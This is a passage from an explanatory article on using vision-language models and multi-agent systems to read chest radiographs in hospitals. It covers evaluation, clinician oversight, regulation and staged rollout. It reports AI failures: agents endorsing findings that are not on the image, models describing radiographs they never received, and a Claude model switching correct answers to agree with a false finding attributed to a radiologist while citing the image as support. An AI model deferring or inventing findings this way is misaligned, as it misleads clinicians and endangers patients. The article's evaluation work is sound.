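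Every photograph in the main test carried a deliberate fault, so the 71% figure does not estimate how often errors coincide in a hospital. Blur and compression raised stable errors to 18% or 19% in all three set-ups, and the extra steps did not clearly make things worse. The effect of step order recurred on photographs from an Argentine hospital, where both parts were wrong in 49% of cases when cropping came first and 31% when it did not. Paul and colleagues suggest comparing specific diagnoses instead of yes-or-no answers, because two wrong diagnoses can differ, but they did not test this.

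### Agents that approve each other's mistakes

Some systems assign several roles to one model and have the resulting agents review each other. *UCAgents* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a structured version. Two agents answer separately. If they agree, a supervisor checks their reasoning against the image. If they disagree, or the supervisor rejects their answer, two critics each look for flaws in one of the competing answers. A leader then asks each critic one question and decides.

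In one failure, the question was whether a microscope image showed branching, finger-like growths with a particular type of nucleus. Both agents described these features, although the image did not show them, and the supervisor approved their answer, finding "no evident misinterpretation". All the agents ran on the same model and misread the image in the same way, so another round of review would probably have changed nothing.

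This may be common. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the answers that both agents gave and the supervisor approved were right 73.5% of the time, so more than a quarter were wrong. Answers that went to the critics because the first two agents disagreed were right 61.1% of the time, so agreement was only a modest sign of accuracy.

A model reviewing its own work can still catch something it missed at first. In another case from the paper, both agents reported no mass on a chest radiograph, but the supervisor detected a small nodule at the base of the right lung, and the final answer was correct. Feng and colleagues conclude that their method makes a model more consistent but cannot add medical knowledge or perception that the model lacks.

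### Missing, mislabelled and poor images

In a pipeline with several components, the software check for a missing file has to run at each component that uses the image. The radiograph might reach the classifier but not the vision-language model, which could then describe a radiograph it never received. Asadi and colleagues point out that the invented description can pass into other agents, reports and clinical decisions.

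A model can also misread an intact file by misidentifying what kind of image it shows. An X-ray taken from the front of a patient in bed makes the heart look larger than the standard view from behind does. If the model treats it as a standard view, it may wrongly report an enlarged heart. *MedEvo* (2026) lists this kind of mistake among five types of visual misreading and pairs each with a re-check. For a wrongly identified scan type, the model verifies how the image was taken before it reads any features. For a wrong side, it rechecks landmarks and orientation. The hospital's software can often read the view from the image file and add it to the prompt, but staff should check a sample because these labels can be wrong.

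Any component that judges image quality should be able to stop the diagnosis and request a new radiograph. In UCAgents' other published failure, two agents gave conflicting answers on whether a chest radiograph showed abnormal lung tissue. One critic correctly flagged the image as too poor to tell. The system had no "cannot tell" option, so the leader still had to choose an answer. It chose "Yes" after writing that the lungs appeared normal.

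### One model or a debate

A single vision-language model needs the least computation and is the usual baseline for the other designs. Debate adds agents that argue for or against an answer. Like UCAgents, *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026) tests a version of debate. One agent proposes a diagnosis, and an opponent uses a separate image encoder to search for regions that contradict it. If the diagnosis is pneumonia, for example, the opponent might look for clear lung. A mediator then weighs the evidence.

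| Design | Model | Questions | Correct (%) | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | GPT-4 | PathVQA | 57.9 | $9 |
| Open debate (MDAgents) | GPT-4 | PathVQA | 65.3 | $375 |
| Structured review (Feng and colleagues) | GPT-4 | PathVQA | 71.3 | $45 |
| One model | GPT-5.1 | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | 68.1 | $6 |
| Debate with image evidence (Lu and Su) | GPT-5.1 | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | 76.3 | $22.50 |

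For GPT-5.1, the debate produced about 82 more correct answers per 1,000 questions for an extra $16.50, or 20 cents per additional correct answer. That is very little compared with the cost of a radiologist's time, though the delay might matter in an emergency department. The gain from structured review was smaller for stronger models, averaging 11.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 3.5 points for the 72-billion-parameter version, so a current frontier model might gain less.

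The benefit seems to come from looking at the image again rather than from the debate. When Lu and Su removed the opponent's image search, so that the agents debated only in words, accuracy with GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 63.2%. It is unclear whether this verbal debate beat a single GPT-4o, because the paper gives the single model's accuracy as 60.5% in one table and 65.0% in another. Three of the other multi-agent systems that Feng and colleagues tested on PathVQA scored between 41% and 46%, well below GPT-4 alone. These accuracy scores don't measure how many errors the agents agreed on, which the hospital would need to know before treating their agreement as a safety check.

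### A specialised reader feeding a text model

The reader-plus-text design lets staff measure each part's errors separately. Suppose the classifier's findings are right for 85% of patients. If the text model then diagnoses 90% of those patients correctly, and 30% of the others from their history alone, overall accuracy is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 81%

Staff can then run the oracle condition by giving the text model findings that radiologists have corrected. Accuracy rises from 81% to 90% if the text model does equally well on all patients. The classifier accounts for those 9 points of the shortfall, and the other 10 would remain even with a perfect classifier. A single vision-language model would have to beat the pipeline's 81% on the same patients.

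The disadvantage is that labels leave out much of what an image shows. For the breathless woman, "enlarged heart 0.84, fluid 0.91" omits that the enlargement is marked and that the fluid is on the left and small in amount. If the classifier has no category for fractures, her healed rib fracture is left out too. The text model cannot check the image, and it may fill the gaps with findings that usually accompany heart failure. The tuberculosis study described earlier suggests that the lost detail matters even when the list of findings is correct.

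More detailed output reduces the loss. In *CardAIc-Agents* (2025), the text model DeepSeek-R1 receives results from several heart specialists' tools, including wave durations from heart tracings, outlines of the heart's chambers on ultrasound and a preliminary diagnosis from a fine-tuned multimodal model. A chest radiograph reader could likewise report a finding's side, size and change since the last image. *Glass-box agentic-style workflow for multiclass cine cardiac magnetic resonance imaging classification* (2026) also separates perception from reasoning when classifying moving MRI images of the heart, aiming to make each diagnosis auditable.

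The largest reported advantage for specialised image-reading models comes from *MARCUS*, a system for heart tracings, ultrasound and MRI. It has one small vision-language model for each kind of image and a component that combines their answers. On cases with several kinds of image it scored 70%, while GPT-5 Thinking scored 22% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think 27%. But its developers trained the specialised models on more than 13 million cardiac images and signals, and the general models had no such training. The result is therefore good evidence that specialised training helps, but much weaker evidence that dividing the work between models caused the gain. The training is also the main cost, and few hospitals could afford to do it themselves.

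### Separate steps with verification

*XMedFusion* (Riaz, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) splits the writing of a chest radiograph report among four components. One describes the image, another lists findings and their locations in a structured form, and a third drafts a report from similar past cases. The fourth combines their outputs and repeatedly checks the result against the visual evidence. On 590 test images from the public IU X-ray collection, a language model rated the reports' accuracy at 6.93 out of 10, compared with 2.34 for LLaVA-Med, an older single model.

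That comparison does not show how much verification itself helps. The components that write text run on MedGemma 1.5 4B, a newer model than LLaVA-Med, so a fair test would compare the full system with MedGemma alone. The retrieved reports also came from the same collection as the test images, which helps the system match their style. The component that describes the image and the one that lists the findings share an encoder. If the encoder misses the woman's fluid, both may leave it out, and the final check has no independent evidence to reveal the omission. The hospital would have to run and maintain four components instead of one, and the benefits are uncertain.

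### Comparing answers with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a check that runs while the system is in use. A coordinating component asks a model the same question with the image, without it and in different words. If the answers with and without the image are similar, the system treats the answer as a possible mirage. The researchers report that, in a companion study of cardiac models, this approach reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero and preserved diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages. *MARCUS* uses this kind of check and also reports a rate of 0%.

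The check needs at least one more run per question, which roughly doubles the model's cost. At GPT-5.1's price in the table, that means $12 per 1,000 questions instead of $6.

Comparing the model's output with and without the radiograph can raise false alarms when the text and image support the same finding. With the woman's history in the prompt, the model may give an enlarged heart a probability of 0.90 without the radiograph and 0.92 with it. The small difference could mean that the model ignored the radiograph, or that the radiograph confirmed what her swollen ankles already suggested. Staff should apply the check to descriptions of the image, with the history removed from the prompt. A detailed description is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it is less likely to match the model's default by chance.

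The check also misses errors that depend on an image. If the model mistakes a shadow for pneumonia, removing the image changes its answer, so the check doesn't catch the error. *ECG Mirage* (2026) describes a related problem, in which adding a heart tracing can improve a model's predictions even when the correct patient's tracing helps no more than one from a patient with a different outcome. Detecting this requires the image swaps described earlier, which the hospital can run before introducing the system instead of for every patient.

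### Choosing and testing a design

No study here compares all the designs on the same patients with the same model, so the choice depends partly on which errors the hospital can detect. For the breathless patients, a reasonable starting point is to pair a specialised classifier for dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung, with a vision-language model that has a different encoder and describes the radiograph. Neither should receive the other's output, because in the skin study the retrieved cases helped to spread the error. Software compares their findings one by one and sends disagreements to a radiologist. A text model ranks the diagnoses only after that comparison, and another check confirms that it has not changed the findings, because some agents changed findings even when copying correct ones.

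The hospital can test this design by planting faults in the records of 200 past patients whom the system diagnosed correctly. Staff introduce one fault at a time: they withhold the radiograph from one component, substitute a side view, blur the image, or add a false finding to the classifier's output. For each fault, they count how many diagnoses become wrong and how many of those the system flags. If a false report of pneumonia makes 70 diagnoses wrong and the system flags 20, the other 50 go unflagged, which is 25% of the 200 patients (95% confidence interval about 19% to 31%).

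Withheld files should produce no hidden errors, since ordinary software can detect every missing file. For the other faults, staff should compare designs by their hidden errors as well as their accuracy on clean records. They should repeat the test whenever a developer changes the order of the steps or how the software crops and resizes images, even if the models stay the same.

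## Placing a clinician after the model

The usual safeguard for all these designs is a doctor who checks the output. The doctor may correct the model, but may also accept its errors or reject a correct answer. The hospital therefore has to measure how the doctor and the model perform together.

Take 1,000 breathless patients, and a model that is wrong about 150 of them. If doctors accept 60% of its wrong answers and correct the rest, 90 errors survive. If they also overrule 4% of the 850 right answers, they add 34:

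errors of the pair = 150 × 0.60 + 850 × 0.04 = 124

Doctors who would have made 120 errors on their own make slightly more with this model, even though they correct 60 of its mistakes. With these numbers, the model helps only if doctors accept fewer than 57% of its wrong answers.

A clinician working with a model can also do worse than the model alone. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers interpreted 35 chest radiographs more accurately when an AI model had prefilled the report, but the model alone was more accurate than the readers with its help. The readers saw the same radiographs in three sessions, and the AI-assisted session always came last, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

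### Radiologists working from AI drafts

Aidoc's First Read drafts a full report from a CT scan or chest radiograph, and a radiologist then edits it. On 30 November 2026, the company released preliminary results from more than 20,000 cases (*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Independent specialists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest radiographs, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

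In a sample this large, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could be due to bias. Unless the cases were assigned at random, more careful radiologists may have chosen to use First Read, or radiologists may have used it on easier cases. Any error that the reviewer also overlooked would count as agreement. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes the product and are weak evidence of how much a draft improves a report.

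*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a report-drafting model in live use at Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system. The model received the radiograph, an earlier image and the reason for the examination, and usually wrote a draft within seconds. The study compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the model. The average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues who didn't use the model became no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up does not explain the drop.

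The radiologists' edits typically amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for chest radiographs and 63% for other body parts. Peer reviewers who scored 400 reports from each period found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

These results do not rule out a modest increase in serious errors. If 4% of reports contained a serious error, comparing two groups of 400 reports would give a 95% confidence interval extending almost 3 percentage points either side of the measured difference. Later corrections include only the errors that someone noticed. The study was not randomised. Huang and colleagues also built the model, and eight of these 14 researchers reported patents or patent applications.

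*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) is closer to a test of how well radiologists check drafts, because the researchers planted one to three errors in half of them. Three radiologists took 435 seconds per case with the drafts and 573 with a standard template. The rate of clinically significant errors did not change significantly, but with only three radiologists, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

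Less experienced radiologists may gain in quality too. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports that began as AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality, and the others scored 4.12. According to the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), at least three experts preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of cases. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital used it, so these results do not show that a junior doctor's check is enough.

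### Time spent on corrections

How much time AI saves radiologists depends on what it gives them. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest radiographs in which AI saved about two seconds on normal images and no time on those with findings. A likely reason is that radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

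A draft can also save typing. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), the time for an abnormal radiograph fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists' average self-reported time for CT fell from 26 minutes to 13. The radiologists also said the AI had not shown them any finding they had missed. The study did not measure accuracy.

Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which develops radiology AI, gave smaller figures in an interview with Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Across eight million reports, drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays.

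Some of the time saved on reading can go into editing. *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) describes a brain MRI study in which AI cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but editing took longer when AI drafted the conclusion. The hospital should therefore time the whole job, from opening the image to signing the report.

### When the AI is deliberately wrong

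Real errors may be too rare to show how clinicians respond to them, so researchers add some deliberately. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

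*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested false alarms by having nine readers examine 20 scans of the brain's arteries, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, an arterial bulge that can burst. The last two columns of the table cover those scans.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right (%) | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong (%) | Scans rated normal, no AI (%) | Scans rated normal, false AI mark (%) |
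|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In the aneurysm study, the false marks did not sway the very experienced radiologists, though that result is based on only 30 readings.

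Skill does not always protect a reader either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of older mammography software by Povyakalo and colleagues. The software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six best by 14.5. The paper also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Labelling text as AI-generated may therefore offer little protection.

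The mammography figures overstate the harm from a system that is rarely wrong. The inexperienced readers would average 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8 = 62% correct if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and 77% if 5% were wrong and they followed wrong suggestions equally often. They might follow wrong suggestions more often, because people tend to trust a system that seldom fails. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, feedback from a fairly poor model still helped student and qualified radiographers (the staff who take the images) overall. When the feedback was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the qualified staff.

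Doctors also reject correct advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors who were looking for early cancer in the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. A correct suggestion led them to change a wrong diagnosis to the right one in only 8%. Training doctors to distrust the model could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

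When a doctor and the model disagree, asking the model again is a poor way to settle the question. Roy and colleagues gave Claude models false findings about images that the models had already interpreted correctly. Claude Opus 5 changed 1 of its 13 correct answers when the false finding came from a software tool, and 10 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. In the radiologist condition, its explanations typically cited the image in support of the new answer. The experiment was small, and the two conditions differed in how the finding was delivered as well as in its supposed source. Still, a doctor who types "I think she has a collapsed lung" may get agreement instead of a second opinion, so doctors should ask for the model's description before sharing their own view.

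### Checking a claim about an image

If the text-only system states that the 76-year-old woman's heart is enlarged, an emergency doctor can check the statement against the radiologist's report. The radiologist who signed the report is accountable for it and can answer questions about it. If a vision-language model makes the same statement from the radiograph, the doctor has no signed report to check it against and has to read the radiograph, which takes the skill that the radiologist used to supply.

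A doctor who cannot interpret the image will probably judge the model's description by whether it fits the patient. The doctor would then accept an enlarged heart that the model had guessed from the patient's history, so the doctor's agreement adds little evidence that the image shows one.

Showing doctors where to look can help them. AuntMinnie's *AI lifts nonradiologists' x-ray interpretation skill levels* describes Chest-CAD, a specialised system that marks suspicious regions on a radiograph and assigns each to one of eight categories. But marks can also mislead, as the false aneurysm marks did when many of the inexperienced readers accepted them.

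The hospital can limit what doctors do with a description that no radiologist has signed. Doctors could use it to request an urgent reading or move a patient up the queue, but not to send the patient home or start a treatment that would be dangerous if the description were wrong. The screen should show that the description is unsigned, and the hospital should decide in advance who is accountable for acting on it.

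### What regulators had cleared by late 2026

Software that flags urgent scans has a clear route to market. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a2z-Omni-Triage to flag CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). A radiologist still reads every scan and writes the report.

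Report drafting was at an earlier stage. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting chest radiograph reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product. Aidoc still described First Read as investigational at the end of November. *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026) reported in December that Harrison.ai's drafting model has the same designation.

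Mall and colleagues state that neither version of Harrison.Rad had clearance for clinical use in any jurisdiction. They also cite an independent 2025 evaluation in which participants judged the first version's drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

A US clearance covers a particular device and a stated use. The manufacturer needs a new one before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing a text-only model with one that accepts images would almost certainly be such a change, because it alters both the input and the purpose. For smaller updates, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result. In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis generally needs certification from a notified body, an independent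 organisation that assesses medical devices. The manufacturer also needs that body's approval for significant changes.

A hospital that connects a cleared product to a different model cannot assume that the clearance still applies, and may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to name the exact model version and give notice before changing it.

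### Running the new system silently

The hospital can first run the new system alongside the old one without showing the new system's output to the treating doctors. Huang and colleagues tested alerts for a collapsed lung this way. In 80 days, their system screened 97,651 radiographs and raised 78 alerts, 56 of them correct. Radiologists had called the treating team about 33 cases that met the system's criteria. The system flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 73% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 85%). Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

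The alerts were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large collapsed lung went home from the emergency department because the preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The test was silent, so it could not prevent this, but a live alert might have.

If the breathless woman's hospital sees 20 patients like her a day, three months would provide about 1,800 cases. If the two systems rank different diagnoses first for 10% of patients, staff would have two disagreements a day to review. The reviewers should judge each one against later test results, without knowing which system gave which answer. They should also confirm that each patient received the right care, since the silent system may have found something the doctors missed.

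Such reviews can find both the clinician's errors and the model's. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists at Northwell Health in New York agreed with Aidoc's detector for clots in the lung on 97.8% of 32,501 CT scans over 18 months. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* adds that the software was right in 23% of the disagreements, or about nine of roughly 40 a month.

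Reviewing only disagreements would miss errors that both systems make. Kottler suggested to Hall that a language model compare the AI's output with the radiologists' reports, and that a radiologist then check a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. If the hospital checked 100 of its 1,620 agreements and found three errors, it would estimate about 49 errors among all the agreements, but the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 138. A larger sample would narrow that range.

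### Limited use and a rule for switching back

Silent running cannot show how doctors respond to the output. The next stage should start with a few doctors during the day, when a radiologist's report soon follows. For each patient, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer and a final one after. These records show how often doctors accept wrong answers and overrule right ones. If the software also withholds the model's answer for a random half of patients, the hospital can compare care with and without it. Dangerous errors will be too rare to study this way, so staff should plant them in old cases during training sessions, never in live care.

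Once radiologists see the model's output, their reports are no longer an independent standard for judging it. A radiologist who accepts a model's error writes a report that agrees with it, so the model would appear more accurate in the monitoring data as radiologists became less critical. To avoid this, radiologists could read a random 5% of cases before seeing any AI output.

The hospital should also decide before launch which results would make it switch back. Suppose that 2% of cases had a severe error during the trial and that staff review 200 random cases a month, so they would expect four severe errors. If the rule were to switch back at nine or more, there would be a false alarm in about 2% of months, which means about one year in five would have at least one. If the error rate doubled, staff would detect it within a month about 40% of the time and within three months nearly 80% of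 the time. A lower threshold would catch an increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

Some events should stop use of the model immediately, whatever the monthly count. These include the model describing a radiograph it never received, a report being attached to the wrong patient, and serious harm from a finding that the model invented or missed. The system should return to silent running when the model is replaced with a new version.

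The old system works from radiologists' reports, so a hospital that has cut its reporting staff since the switch could restart the software but would have no reports to put into it. The hospital should keep both the old system and enough radiologists to write reports for it until the new system has run long enough to justify giving them up.
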